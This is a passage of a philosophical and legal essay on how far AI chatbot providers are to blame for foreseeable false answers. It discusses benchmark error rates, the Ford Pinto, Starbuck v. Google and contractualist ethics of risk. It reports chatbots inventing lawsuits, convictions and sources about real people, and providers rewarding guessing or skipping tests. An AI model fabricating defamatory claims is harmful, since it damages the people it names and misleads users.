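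The Decoder reports that Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Its main complaints were that SimpleQA does not resemble what people usually search for and that some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. The first complaint is fair, so 9% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for everyday searches. The true rate of falsehood could also be higher than the test suggests, because Oumi counted an Overview as right if it answered the question, even if it got something else wrong. The finding about unsupported claims is less certain. Webb concedes that Google may have given Gemini text that Oumi could not see, and Oumi's staff checked only small samples by hand.

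Web search probably removes a good deal of error. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the test by Kalai and colleagues, apparently without searching, compared with 91% in the test with search. The two tests graded different selections of questions and may have used different versions of Gemini 3, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of search.

Google can also abstain with little loss to the user. Some of Oumi's searches produced no Overview, and a person who sees none still has the list of links. That person loses much less than someone who gets a refusal from a chatbot that offers nothing else. So it is reasonable to expect a higher threshold for answering from AI search summaries, including the one containing the accusation against Wolf River.

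*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team arranged the prompts in groups of four related ones. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got every prompt in a group right only 85.8% of the time. Small error rates adding up would explain much of that drop, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each prompt would get all four right about 89% of the time. The team selected prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so these are not everyday error rates.

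The results help separate chosen errors from residual ones. Giving models more time to reason improved their answers on text and symbols far more than on images, and visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. A provider that limits reasoning to save money is therefore choosing some of its text errors, but many visual errors would remain however long the model reasoned. A provider's choice of model can matter even more. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of groups with every answer right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The comparison included both fast and more capable models from each company, and each company decides which of them its users get.

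### Foreseeable errors and public tolerances

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) call AI falsehoods "a foreseeable engineering risk". They model one attention head, a component that determines how much weight each earlier word gets in predicting the next. They then simulate drafting a legal brief based on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In the simulation, the output is sound legal analysis for six steps and then turns to a fabricated case.

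The paper stipulates the numbers that represent sound analysis and fabrication, and real models are far more complicated, so its calculation cannot predict when a real chatbot will invent something. Its criticism is also aimed mainly at lawyers who file briefs without checking them. But a provider that has measured its error rate can foresee errors without that physics. This supports premise 1 but gives little support to premise 2, because residual errors are just as foreseeable as chosen ones.

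Makers of other products also foresee defects, and the tolerated level is sometimes public. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes the levels of natural defects at which it may act against a food. For peanut butter, the level is an average of 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams. The agency sets these levels because growers and processors can't practicably remove every defect, and it sets them only for defects that pose no health hazard. On paper, at least, the government tolerates residual defects but not chosen ones. Manufacturers may not treat the levels as targets, and federal rules require them to reduce defects to the lowest level currently feasible and forbid them to dilute a bad batch with a clean one.

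Factories and their customers openly choose to accept some defects. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a random sample from each shipment and accepts or rejects the whole shipment based on the result. For example, a buyer might test 80 parts and accept the shipment if no more than two are defective. The buyer would then accept about 95% of shipments in which 1% of the parts are defective, and about 23% of shipments in which 5% are. The buyer knows that some bad parts will get through and accepts them because testing every part would cost too much.

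Nobody thinks this arrangement is shameful, because the buyer agreed to the tolerance and can plan for the bad parts. A chatbot's provider usually sets the tolerance alone, and Google's notice that "AI responses may include mistakes" gives no error rate. Wolf River had no say in the tolerance and could not plan for it. Many false answers are also harmful, so the case for tolerating harmless insect fragments does not apply to them.

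Premise 2 is most convincing for guesses that the provider can detect. If a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, or names a company that appears on none of the pages cited for it, the provider could withhold the answer. The premise is least convincing for confident errors that no available check would flag. Removing many of the errors in between would also remove some right answers or cost the provider money, and we cannot tell from the error rate alone whether the provider struck a reasonable balance. Product liability law raises a similar problem over whether a reasonable alternative design was available. Some of these trade-offs are easy to judge, however. Outside a quiz, it is hard to see why anyone would want a chatbot to give ten more false answers to get one more true one.

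## Knowing that some answers will be false without knowing which

A provider that tests its chatbot before release may learn that about 2% of the answers will be false. This is statistical knowledge, meaning that the provider knows a large set of answers contains falsehoods but cannot identify them. It has item-level knowledge only if it knows, or somebody has told it, that a particular answer is false. Premise 1 of the argument for a moral difference credits providers with statistical knowledge. A liar has item-level knowledge, as does a publisher who knowingly prints a false story. The argument works only if statistical knowledge carries some of the same blame as item-level knowledge.

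### The author who expects mistakes

Writers of long books have statistical knowledge too. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines a writer whose earlier books drew corrections from readers and reviewers. She believes every statement in her new book, but experience gives her good reason to believe that at least one is false, and she admits this in the preface. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because if every statement in the body of the book is true, the one in the preface is false.

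Makinson tentatively proposes that a belief can be rational even if the set it belongs to is not. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface, but together they are inconsistent. He concedes that this has a "perhaps unwelcome" implication, since she would have to change her beliefs to make the whole set rational, and she cannot tell which statement to give up.

Her position looks less strange if we allow for degrees of confidence. Suppose the book contains 1,000 statements, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. She should therefore be almost certain of each statement and still think that the book probably contains at least one false one.

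A provider seems to be in the same position, with larger numbers. If a chatbot gives a million answers, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the provider should expect about 20,000 false answers, and almost certainly between 19,500 and 20,500. In practice the number is harder to predict because errors cluster, since people who ask the same question may get the same wrong answer, but the provider can hardly doubt that there will be thousands.

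Unlike the provider, though, the author has considered each sentence and believes it. Presumably nobody at Google had considered whether the state had sued Wolf River before the claim appeared in an AI Overview, so nobody there believed or disbelieved it. When one of the author's sentences turns out to be false, she can reply that she thought it was true, but a provider can't say that about most of its chatbot's answers.

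A provider's lack of a belief about each answer is not a fault in itself. A company that makes thermometers has no beliefs about the temperature in any customer's kitchen, and it knows that some readings will be wrong. Nobody calls it reckless as long as the thermometers are accurate enough for their purpose and the packaging states how accurate they are. The company is entitled to sell them because it has evidence that they are reliable. A provider could defend itself in the same way, but its defense would depend entirely on the evidence of reliability, because no author has thought about the individual answers.

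An average error rate is weak evidence for this purpose. Suppose that 10,000 of the million answers are about lawsuits against small firms, and 3,000 of those are false. If the other 990,000 include 17,000 falsehoods, the overall error rate is still 2%. A provider that knows only the overall rate has no reason to treat questions about these lawsuits differently, but one that has tested those questions separately knows that the chatbot gets three in ten wrong, and can add a check or have it decline to answer.

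For some kinds of question, knowing a model's error rate comes close to knowing that a particular answer is false. Kalai and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 76.8% of the difficult SimpleQA questions wrongly. Anyone who knows that figure should expect the model's next answer to a question of that type to be false. Makinson's author could not expect most of the statements in a chapter of her own book to be false and still believe them.

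### Workers on a building site

Lawyers have considered statistical knowledge mainly in cases of injury and death. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons discusses it at length in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). One of his examples is a company that goes ahead with a large construction project although it can predict that some workers will die even with good precautions.

Suppose 10,000 people work on the project, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed. The company should expect five deaths, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, people cause a result knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Read literally, this definition would make the company's directors knowing killers. The law does not treat them that way, and Simons defends, with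 qualifications, the distinction between the two kinds of knowledge.

The best reason for the distinction concerns scale. Suppose a small builder has 20 workers who all face the same risk, and the chance of a death on the job is 1%. If 500 such builders merge, the new company can be almost certain that somebody will die, but no worker is in more danger and no manager is taking less care. It would be absurd to consider these careful builders killers because they merged.

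The same point applies to chatbots. If a start-up's chatbot has a 2% error rate and answers ten questions, there is about an 18% chance that at least one answer is false. Google could have the same error rate and be certain of giving many false answers every day. So premise 1 is true of large providers mostly because they answer so many questions, and we can infer little from it about how careful they are.

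Careful builders are also easier to defend because their workers know the job is dangerous and are paid to do it, and because people need buildings. Whether such benefits can justify spreading a small risk over many people is a separate question, and a harder one for providers, since Wolf River had not agreed to take on any risk.

Not knowing who the victim will be is no excuse by itself. Someone who poisons one of 100 jars on a supermarket shelf does not know who will buy it, and each shopper's risk may be small. If the buyer dies, the poisoner is still a murderer, because he had no legitimate purpose and his single act made a death very likely. The building company, by contrast, can be certain of a death only over thousands of working days, and its managers were trying to keep people alive on every one of them.

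The builder's defense also gets weaker as the group at risk gets smaller. The commentary in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, would count a foreseen harm as intentional only if the person was substantially certain of harming a particular victim or somebody in a small group in one place. A foreman who learns that a scaffold is about to collapse may not know which of the four people on it will be hurt, but he can get all four down. If he leaves them there, he cannot compare himself to a company that expects a few deaths over five years.

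A company that saves money by not buying harnesses cannot use the careful builder's defense, even if it doesn't know who will fall, because it could have prevented some of the deaths. A provider that skips a cheap check on damaging claims resembles this company. If the provider has also discovered that its chatbot often invents lawsuits against small firms, and still lets it answer questions about them, its position is somewhat closer to the foreman's. The comparison is imperfect because there may be thousands of such firms, but the provider knows they are at risk and how to protect them.

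### Foreseeing a harm and intending it

People can foresee a harm with near certainty and still not intend it. Philosophers often explain the difference with two bomber pilots. One attacks a weapons factory and foresees that the explosion will kill people who live next door. The other bombs the houses because the deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Only the second pilot intends the deaths, because the second plan would fail if all the residents happened to be away, while the first would still work.

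Many philosophers think an intended harm is harder to justify than one that is merely foreseen. Others, particularly those who judge actions by their consequences, think the difference has no moral importance of its own, since the victims suffer the same harm in both cases.

By the pilots' test, an ordinary provider does not intend its chatbot's falsehoods, because it would be delighted if every answer were true. A political operative who sets up a chatbot to invent scandals about a rival does intend the chatbot's falsehoods, because the plan depends on the scandals being false, or at least on voters hearing of scandals that never happened.

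A provider may train its chatbot in a way that rewards guessing, because a chatbot that answers when it is unsure seems more useful than one that declines. The provider then intends the guess but not the falsehood, much as a student who guesses on an exam hopes to be right. This difference matters when the guess has a fair chance of being right. But if the provider's own tests show that most guesses of a certain kind are wrong, hoping they will be right is a poor excuse for having the chatbot make them.

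The first pilot still needs a good enough reason for bombing the factory, and he must avoid any deaths he can. Likewise, a provider that never wanted to defame anybody can answer the most serious charge, but it still has to explain why it accepted the errors it foresaw.

### The Ford Pinto

A company's foresight is easier to prove if somebody has written it down. The most famous example is the Ford Pinto, a car that went on sale in 1970. In the popular story, Ford knew that the fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision but did nothing, because it calculated that compensating the victims would be cheaper than an $11 repair to each car. MacCoun cites a version of this story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* to explain why juries might punish companies for weighing costs against safety.

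The main lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, arose from a real accident. According to the appeal ruling, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely and permanently disfigured. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million.

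In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that much of the rest of the story is wrong. The notorious calculation was real, but Ford did not use it to decide whether to repair the Pinto. Ford produced it in 1973, more than two years after the car went on sale, and sent it to federal safety regulators who were considering a rule about fuel leaks in rollovers. The calculation therefore concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from the whole industry.

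The calculation assumed that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries, at $67,000 each, and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, at $700 each, for a total benefit of about $49.5 million. At $11 per vehicle, the cost came to $137.5 million. The $200,000 figure was the regulators' estimate of what a traffic death cost society, not of what Ford might have to pay in a lawsuit.

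Schwartz also found that the number of deaths was much lower than people believed. *Mother Jones*, the magazine that made the Pinto notorious in 1977, had put it at 500 or more, while federal regulators had recorded 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions. The legend has persisted since Schwartz's article. Almost twenty years later, a columnist for the trade publication WardsAuto mentioned exploding Pintos in a piece about Toyota, and a Ford manager wrote in to correct the claim.

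None of this clears Ford. The jury in *Grimshaw* heard evidence that the company's own crash tests had shown the tank was vulnerable, and that managers had put off inexpensive improvements to save money. The appeal court upheld the reduced punitive award because it thought Ford had weighed lives against profits. Cost-benefit reasoning therefore did play a part in the case, even though the notorious calculation was about something else. But the best ground for blaming Ford is that it knew about a particular weakness in a particular car and could have fixed it cheaply.

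In a criminal case, by contrast, a jury acquitted Ford. Indiana had prosecuted the company for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto in 1978. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that there was so much hostile publicity that Ford was able to have the trial moved some fifty miles, to the small town of Winamac. We can infer little about the civil case from the acquittal, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof and the prosecutors had to show recklessness.

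### What mock jurors punish

The economist W. Kip Viscusi worries that juries punish companies for thinking about risk at all. He cites Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who was thrown from a Chrysler minivan and killed in 1994 when its rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but had decided that the existing one posed no significant risk. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later overturned. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with the death of a child, when they should compare the cost of changing every van with the number of deaths the change would prevent.

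That comparison might not have helped Chrysler. The new latch would have cost $600,000 for a million vans. If we value a life at $3 million, a one in five chance of saving one person was enough to justify the change. Viscusi accepts that a company can do a risk analysis and still make the wrong decision.

In Viscusi's experiment, almost 500 mock jurors considered car accident scenarios that differed in whether the manufacturer had carried out a risk analysis beforehand, and of what kind. According to a working-paper summary, such analyses made punitive damages more frequent. The published article's abstract makes the weaker claim that even a sound analysis "did not reduce the likelihood of punitive damages".

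The cautious version is concerning enough, because a company's sound analysis concluding that a safety feature isn't justified should count in its favor, and in the experiment it did not. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reports two further experiments. In the first, mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the trial presented the economic analysis. In the second, the jurors were unable or unwilling to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

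The effect of presentation allows a more charitable reading of the jurors. They may dislike a company that seems to treat deaths as a budget item, or take the analysis as proof that the managers knew people would die. Neither reaction is foolish. A written analysis is often the best evidence of what a company knew. But it is a mistake to assume that a company without one knew less or cared more.

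Companies may respond by writing less down. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for companies' failure to think systematically about safety. He proposes that companies place a higher value on a life, such as the $9.1 million then used in American transportation policy, and that the law protect them when they do such analyses. In a companion article, he sees General Motors' 2014 recall of cars with faulty ignition switches as typical of a lax safety culture in which companies often do little to balance cost and risk systematically.

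The evidence that lawsuits cause this neglect is weaker than the evidence about mock jurors. Companies have other reasons not to look for problems, such as the cost of fixing them. But the worry is reasonable and applies to chatbots. Providers have to measure overall accuracy to develop their models, so they are unlikely to stop. They could more easily avoid the tests that would matter most to third parties, such as tests of how often a chatbot falsely accuses a named person of a crime.

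Suppose one provider runs that test, finds a false accusation in one of every 200 answers about private individuals, and releases the chatbot unchanged. It is more to blame than if it had had no reason to suspect a problem. A second provider suspects the same problem and cancels the test so that there will be no record of the result. It knows less than the first, but only because it chose not to find out, and it has also given up the chance to fix the problem. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses such ignorance, with examples such as a doctor who injures a patient because he has not kept up with the medical journals. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like this is to blame for the injury or only for failing to read. On either view, the second provider is no less to blame than one that ran the test and then added a check.

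A provider does not deserve blame merely for measuring its error rate, and courts could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by treating a failure to test as seriously as a bad result.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google concerns what a provider knows after someone has complained. The facts below come from his legal complaint, and the judge had to accept them as true when she ruled on Google's motion to dismiss.

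In December 2023 Starbuck, a conservative activist, learned that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him that day, and they corresponded by email. He complained publicly again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received written notices that Starbuck sent on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

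Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI tools made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The statements include invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault, and Google does not argue that any of them is true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard. But Google had combined Bard with Gemini in February 2024, and Bard's 2023 statements are not among the 22. They matter only as evidence that Google had been warned earlier.

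Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to show actual malice. Judge Adams explained that when the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, not just attribute it to the company as a whole. The rule works well for a newspaper, where an editor approved the story and can testify about what she believed. For a chatbot, it isn't clear who the responsible people are. Google argued that Starbuck had notified its lawyers and not the engineers responsible for the output. Adams noted that there is little case law on the point, called the management of such tools "certainly a team effort", and declined to assume that the legal department had no part in it.

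She then described one way Starbuck might prove his case. He could show that the notices identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the chatbot's output, and that those people could have stopped the claims but did nothing while users continued to receive them. Neither side had given Adams the notices, so she did not know which statements they mentioned, if any. Both notices also predate all 22 statements, so they could have identified those claims only if Google's tools had already been making them.

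Other allegations helped Starbuck at this stage. He alleges that the chatbot made up sources, and courts have treated fabrication as possible evidence of malice. He also alleges that it generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and a statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. If Google had engineered such a bias, it would have intended the falsehoods and not merely foreseen them. Adams would not dismiss these allegations before the parties had exchanged evidence, though she called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational". The chatbot's admission is weak evidence, because a chatbot composes statements about its own design the same way it composes statements about Starbuck, and it can make up either.

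The July 24, 2026 ruling only allows the case to proceed. Delaware allows a complaint to proceed if success is reasonably conceivable, a standard closer to "possible" than to "probable". To win, Starbuck would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams distinguished the case from *Walters v. OpenAI*, where the plaintiff relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT could hallucinate and had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that the output "would probably be false".

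Knowing an overall error rate does not usually amount to actual malice, because a provider that expects 2% of its answers to be false should still think any one of them is probably true. A complaint about a particular claim can change that assessment. In principle, a test showing that most answers of a certain kind are false could also change it.

### What a complaint changes

An encyclopedia editor can correct a sentence that a reader complains about, but a provider may receive a complaint about an answer that its chatbot will never give again in the same words. The claim about Wolf River, for example, appeared in several versions.

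Varied wording is not much of an excuse. Once Google knew that the Minnesota Attorney General had not sued Wolf River, it knew that every answer reporting such a lawsuit was false, including answers the system had not yet produced. One complaint can therefore give a provider item-level knowledge of many answers.

New falsehoods about the same person are a harder case. One of the 22 statements was that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. If nobody had seen that claim before, Google could not have learned that it was false from a complaint about Bard and a white supremacist. But Google would have learned from repeated complaints that its AI tools were unreliable about Starbuck in particular. This knowledge is still statistical, but it concerns one identifiable person, just as the foreman's knowledge concerns one scaffold. Google could reasonably have been expected to check any further claim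 that he had committed a crime before showing it to users.

Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding case that required Starbuck to explain this at this stage. The objection has some moral force, because we can't blame people for failing to do the impossible. But a provider that cannot stop its chatbot from inventing crimes can still stop it from answering questions about a particular person's criminal record. Users would lose some true answers, which they could look up elsewhere.

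A provider should investigate complaints rather than simply withhold every answer people complain about, because a politician with a criminal conviction might report a true answer as false to hide it. How thoroughly the provider should investigate depends on how serious the claim is and how easily someone could check it. In the Wolf River case, a Google employee needed only to read the list of defendants in the Attorney General's press release.

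A large company can also receive a complaint that never reaches anyone able to act on it. A lawyer may know that a statement is false but have no access to the system, while the engineers who could block it never see the complaint. The requirement to prove actual malice in particular individuals may then protect the company, since nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility. The company should still be held morally responsible if its managers could easily have arranged for complaints to reach the right people. If Starbuck's account is accurate, one Google employee knew about the false statements for more than two months and tried to help, but could not get them corrected.

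## Small risks imposed on many people

Suppose one chatbot answer in a million contains a falsehood that seriously harms somebody, such as an invented criminal conviction or a dangerous dose of a medicine. Over a billion answers, the provider should expect about 1,000 such harms. If they occur independently, the chance of fewer than 900 is below one in a thousand. Yet if the risk falls evenly on 100 million people, each has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a victim. The provider can't claim that nobody will get hurt, but it may argue that its answers do enough good to make the harms acceptable, much as a city accepts some traffic deaths in return for having roads.

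Someone who repeats a half-remembered fact to a neighbor takes one small risk, whereas a provider makes a single decision that covers a billion answers. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) argues that it can matter a great deal whether we consider risky choices one at a time or all together. A one-in-a-million chance of harm seems negligible in a single answer, but across a billion answers it would be expected to harm about 1,000 people.

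### Adding up benefits and harms

Consequentialists judge a decision by its results, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, favor whatever produces the most total well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that utilitarians would permit driving if its benefits outweigh the expected deaths. If each of the billion answers saves its user one minute, the users gain almost 17 million hours, or nearly two years for each of the 1,000 victims. A utilitarian would ask whether the average victim loses more than that.

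This theory is stricter with providers than it may sound. A stranger's loss counts for as much as a customer's, and the provider must compare releasing the chatbot with every other option, including releasing a safer one. If a check that costs $1 million would prevent 500 of the 1,000 harms, the provider should pay for it as long as the average harm is worse than losing $2,000.

The usual objection to adding up benefits across people is that enough trivial benefits can outweigh one person's agony. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) repeats an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. To rescue him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes and upset millions of viewers. With enough viewers, the utilitarian sum favors leaving Jones where he is, which most people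 find monstrous. By the same reasoning, enough minutes saved for a chatbot's users would outweigh the ruin of any firm it falsely accuses.

Utilitarians can reply that societies already accept some deaths to save people time, for example by setting speed limits above the safest level. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the alternatives do no better, because many of them add up harms and benefits under another name and the rest would forbid all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

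### Justifying the risk to each person

Fried criticizes Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. People may object only on their own behalf, so the television viewers can't add their complaints together. Jones has a stronger complaint than any single viewer, so his takes priority however many viewers there are.

Comparing complaints is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, so a small chance of death gives someone only a weak complaint. Ex post contractualists look at the loss of whoever ends up harmed, so if somebody is sure to die, they count that person's complaint at full strength, even though they can't say who it will be.

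*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes an example that the philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, uses to illustrate the difference. A virus will kill one million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
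| Chancy | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Selective | It saves 999,000 children unharmed and cannot work for 1,000 whom doctors have identified | Certain death | Death |

Frick would choose the chancy vaccine. An ex post contractualist would choose the paralyzing one, because at least one child is virtually certain to die under either of the others.

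Frick argues mainly from what we would do for one child. In Rüger's version, full health is worth 10 to a girl, Ann, life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. The paralyzing vaccine gives her 8 for certain. The chancy vaccine gives her an expected 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same reasoning applies to every other child. If Ann died, we could tell her parents that we had done what was best for her given what anyone knew, but we could not say that to the parents of the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine was never going to save.

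People who ask a chatbot their own questions are in much the same position as Ann. Each of them gets many useful answers and a small risk of a seriously harmful one, and the ex ante view permits the chatbot if the benefits are worth the risk for each user. An ex post contractualist would consider the user who took a fatal dose and forbid the chatbot if it gave the others only convenience. The same reasoning would seem to forbid driving and air travel. Scanlon favored the ex post view in 1998 but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now prefer an ex ante or mixed view.

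The ex post view also has trouble with scale. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the view and counts a harm as foreseeable when somebody is nearly certain to suffer it. The view might then excuse a start-up that gives few answers and condemn a large provider whose answers are no more dangerous, only because it gives more of them. Contractualists can avoid this by judging a general rule for all chatbots instead of one company's output. But all chatbots together give so many answers that somebody is nearly certain to be harmed, so the start-up's chatbot fails the test as well.

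### Victims nobody has identified

A different weakness of the ex ante view is that ignorance can make a harm easier to justify. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. We must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but it will crack and disfigure the hostages inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would save her.

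Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If the villain fires at the weak box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of a life worth 10, so the expected value is about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is about 9.52. On the ex ante view, the verdict therefore reverses and one hostage should be left to die, although making the boxes opaque did not change what would happen to anyone.

Frick has a partial answer. In a similar vaccine case, he thinks we may give the vaccine without finding out which children it won't work for, because the test to identify them is very expensive. By the same reasoning, a provider that could cheaply find out whom its chatbot tends to defame has no excuse for not knowing.

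Steuwer gives full weight to the complaint of anyone whose fate is already settled, even if nobody can name that person. In a case he takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a government has two ways to stop a deadly pathogen. The first will cause a man in Florida to lose his leg. The second will release dust over 40 million Californians and kill the one who has a certain genetic predisposition. Steuwer would choose the first, because the person with the predisposition faces certain death, even though each Californian seems to face a risk of only one in 40 million. If a truly random roulette wheel picked the victim instead, he would allow the risk to the Californians.

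Chance largely determines whom some chatbot errors affect, because the program draws its words at random. Other errors are more likely to affect people in particular circumstances, such as a man who shares his name with a murderer. Wolf River sold solar panels in a state that had sued other solar companies, so it probably had a much higher risk of a false report than the average firm. A provider can't answer those at higher risk by citing the average risk.

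Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, considers how much weight each perspective deserves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who combine them. The philosopher Frances Kamm devised two ambulance policies that show why a combination is attractive. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but they would not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if her five patients died because of the delay. Similarly, a provider may be able to defend releasing a chatbot that will defame somebody. But once the provider knows that the chatbot is defaming Wolf River, the chatbot's general usefulness is no reason to leave the claim in place. Google also has a much weaker case for leaving it there than the driver has for not braking, since nobody dies if Google withholds a sentence about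 a solar installer.

Combined views can still go wrong when one person's loss is certain and everyone else's is only a risk. In an example from Sophia Reibetanz, a hidden mine will seriously injure one of 100 workers unless a person, Z, disarms it, which will give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each worker has only a 1% chance of it. Each worker's complaint, discounted for the odds, is a tenth as strong as Z's, so on these views Z may refuse. On the same grounds, an engineer could refuse to give up a weekend to repair a filter that protects thousands of strangers from a tiny risk of ruin. That can't be right, which is a good reason to let the number of people count when a small sacrifice would prevent a large harm.

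### Better than the alternative

Perhaps the most appealing defense of a chatbot known to make errors is that its users would do worse without it. Suppose users have a million questions. If they asked friends and skimmed forums, they would get wrong answers to 5% of them. If the chatbot gets only 2% wrong, they receive 30,000 fewer wrong answers by using it.

The improvement depends on what users would otherwise have consulted. If the chatbot mostly replaces an encyclopedia with a 1% error rate, it adds 10,000 false answers, so a provider can't pick its worst rival as the baseline. It also has to compare the chatbot with a safer version of itself. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer cites, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a less risky policy would bring similar benefits. The maker of a vaccine that saves thousands of lives still has to keep the vials sterile. Making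 fewer errors than the forums is a reason to release a chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving out an affordable check. The defense therefore covers residual errors and chosen errors that would cost too much to remove, but not those the provider could cheaply avoid.

A chatbot with a lower error rate than older sources can still produce more errors if people use it more. If the chatbot is so convenient that people ask three million questions instead of one million, it gives 60,000 false answers where the old sources gave 50,000. Its users have little to complain about, since they also get 2.94 million right answers instead of 950,000. But a third party falsely accused of fraud in one of the extra false answers may get no benefit from the other answers.

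A lower overall error rate can hide an increase in serious errors. Suppose that in the original million questions, 50 of the 50,000 old errors falsely accused somebody of a crime, and 200 of the chatbot's 20,000 errors do. The chatbot is more accurate overall but makes four times as many false accusations, and a provider can't offset an invented conviction by correcting a thousand wrong dates. If the chatbot made only 20 false accusations, even an ex post contractualist could accept it. Endörfer would let ambulances speed if speeding killed one person and saved two, because the harms are equally bad and fewer people suffer them. Replacing 50 false accusations with 20 is a similar exchange.

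It also matters who the 20 are. If they all share names with criminals, and the old sources rarely confused them with those criminals, the chatbot has greatly increased their risk while reducing other people's. Their position is then more like that of the children the selective vaccine cannot save than like Ann's.

Ann may benefit from the vaccine that might fail her. The standard example of someone who bears a risk without sharing the benefit is Jeb, an Amish farmer. He never flies but lives under a flight path, where debris from a plane might hit him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Jeb can reasonably object even beforehand, since he gets nothing in return. Endörfer thinks the ex ante view permits flying anyway, because Jeb's one-in-a-million risk is small compared with a traveler's loss of all air travel. Endörfer's reading fits contractualism better, since the theory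 compares Jeb's complaint with the traveler's and does not require every risk to benefit the person who bears it.

But the comparison favors flying only because travelers would lose so much without it. Many users would also lose a good deal without chatbots, but they would lose very little if a chatbot declined to accuse a private person or small firm of breaking the law until it had found a source that supported the claim. A stranger can therefore accept the use of chatbots and still reject their making accusations unchecked.

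Another, broader reply to Jeb in the encyclopedia is that he benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even at a slight risk to others. Wolf River benefits from that freedom too, since it can drive its vans even though they may hit people who will never buy a solar panel. Many of the people a chatbot might defame also use chatbots, so they are less like Jeb than they first appear. Still, this freedom no more excuses a provider that neglects its checks than a solar company that neglects its vans' brakes.

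A provider can justify offering the chatbot to users if it is more accurate on average than what they would otherwise have consulted and the provider has made the improvements it can afford. To justify the risk to strangers, the provider must also show that serious falsehoods about people are rare and that it has protected those who are most exposed.

### Compensation for the unlucky

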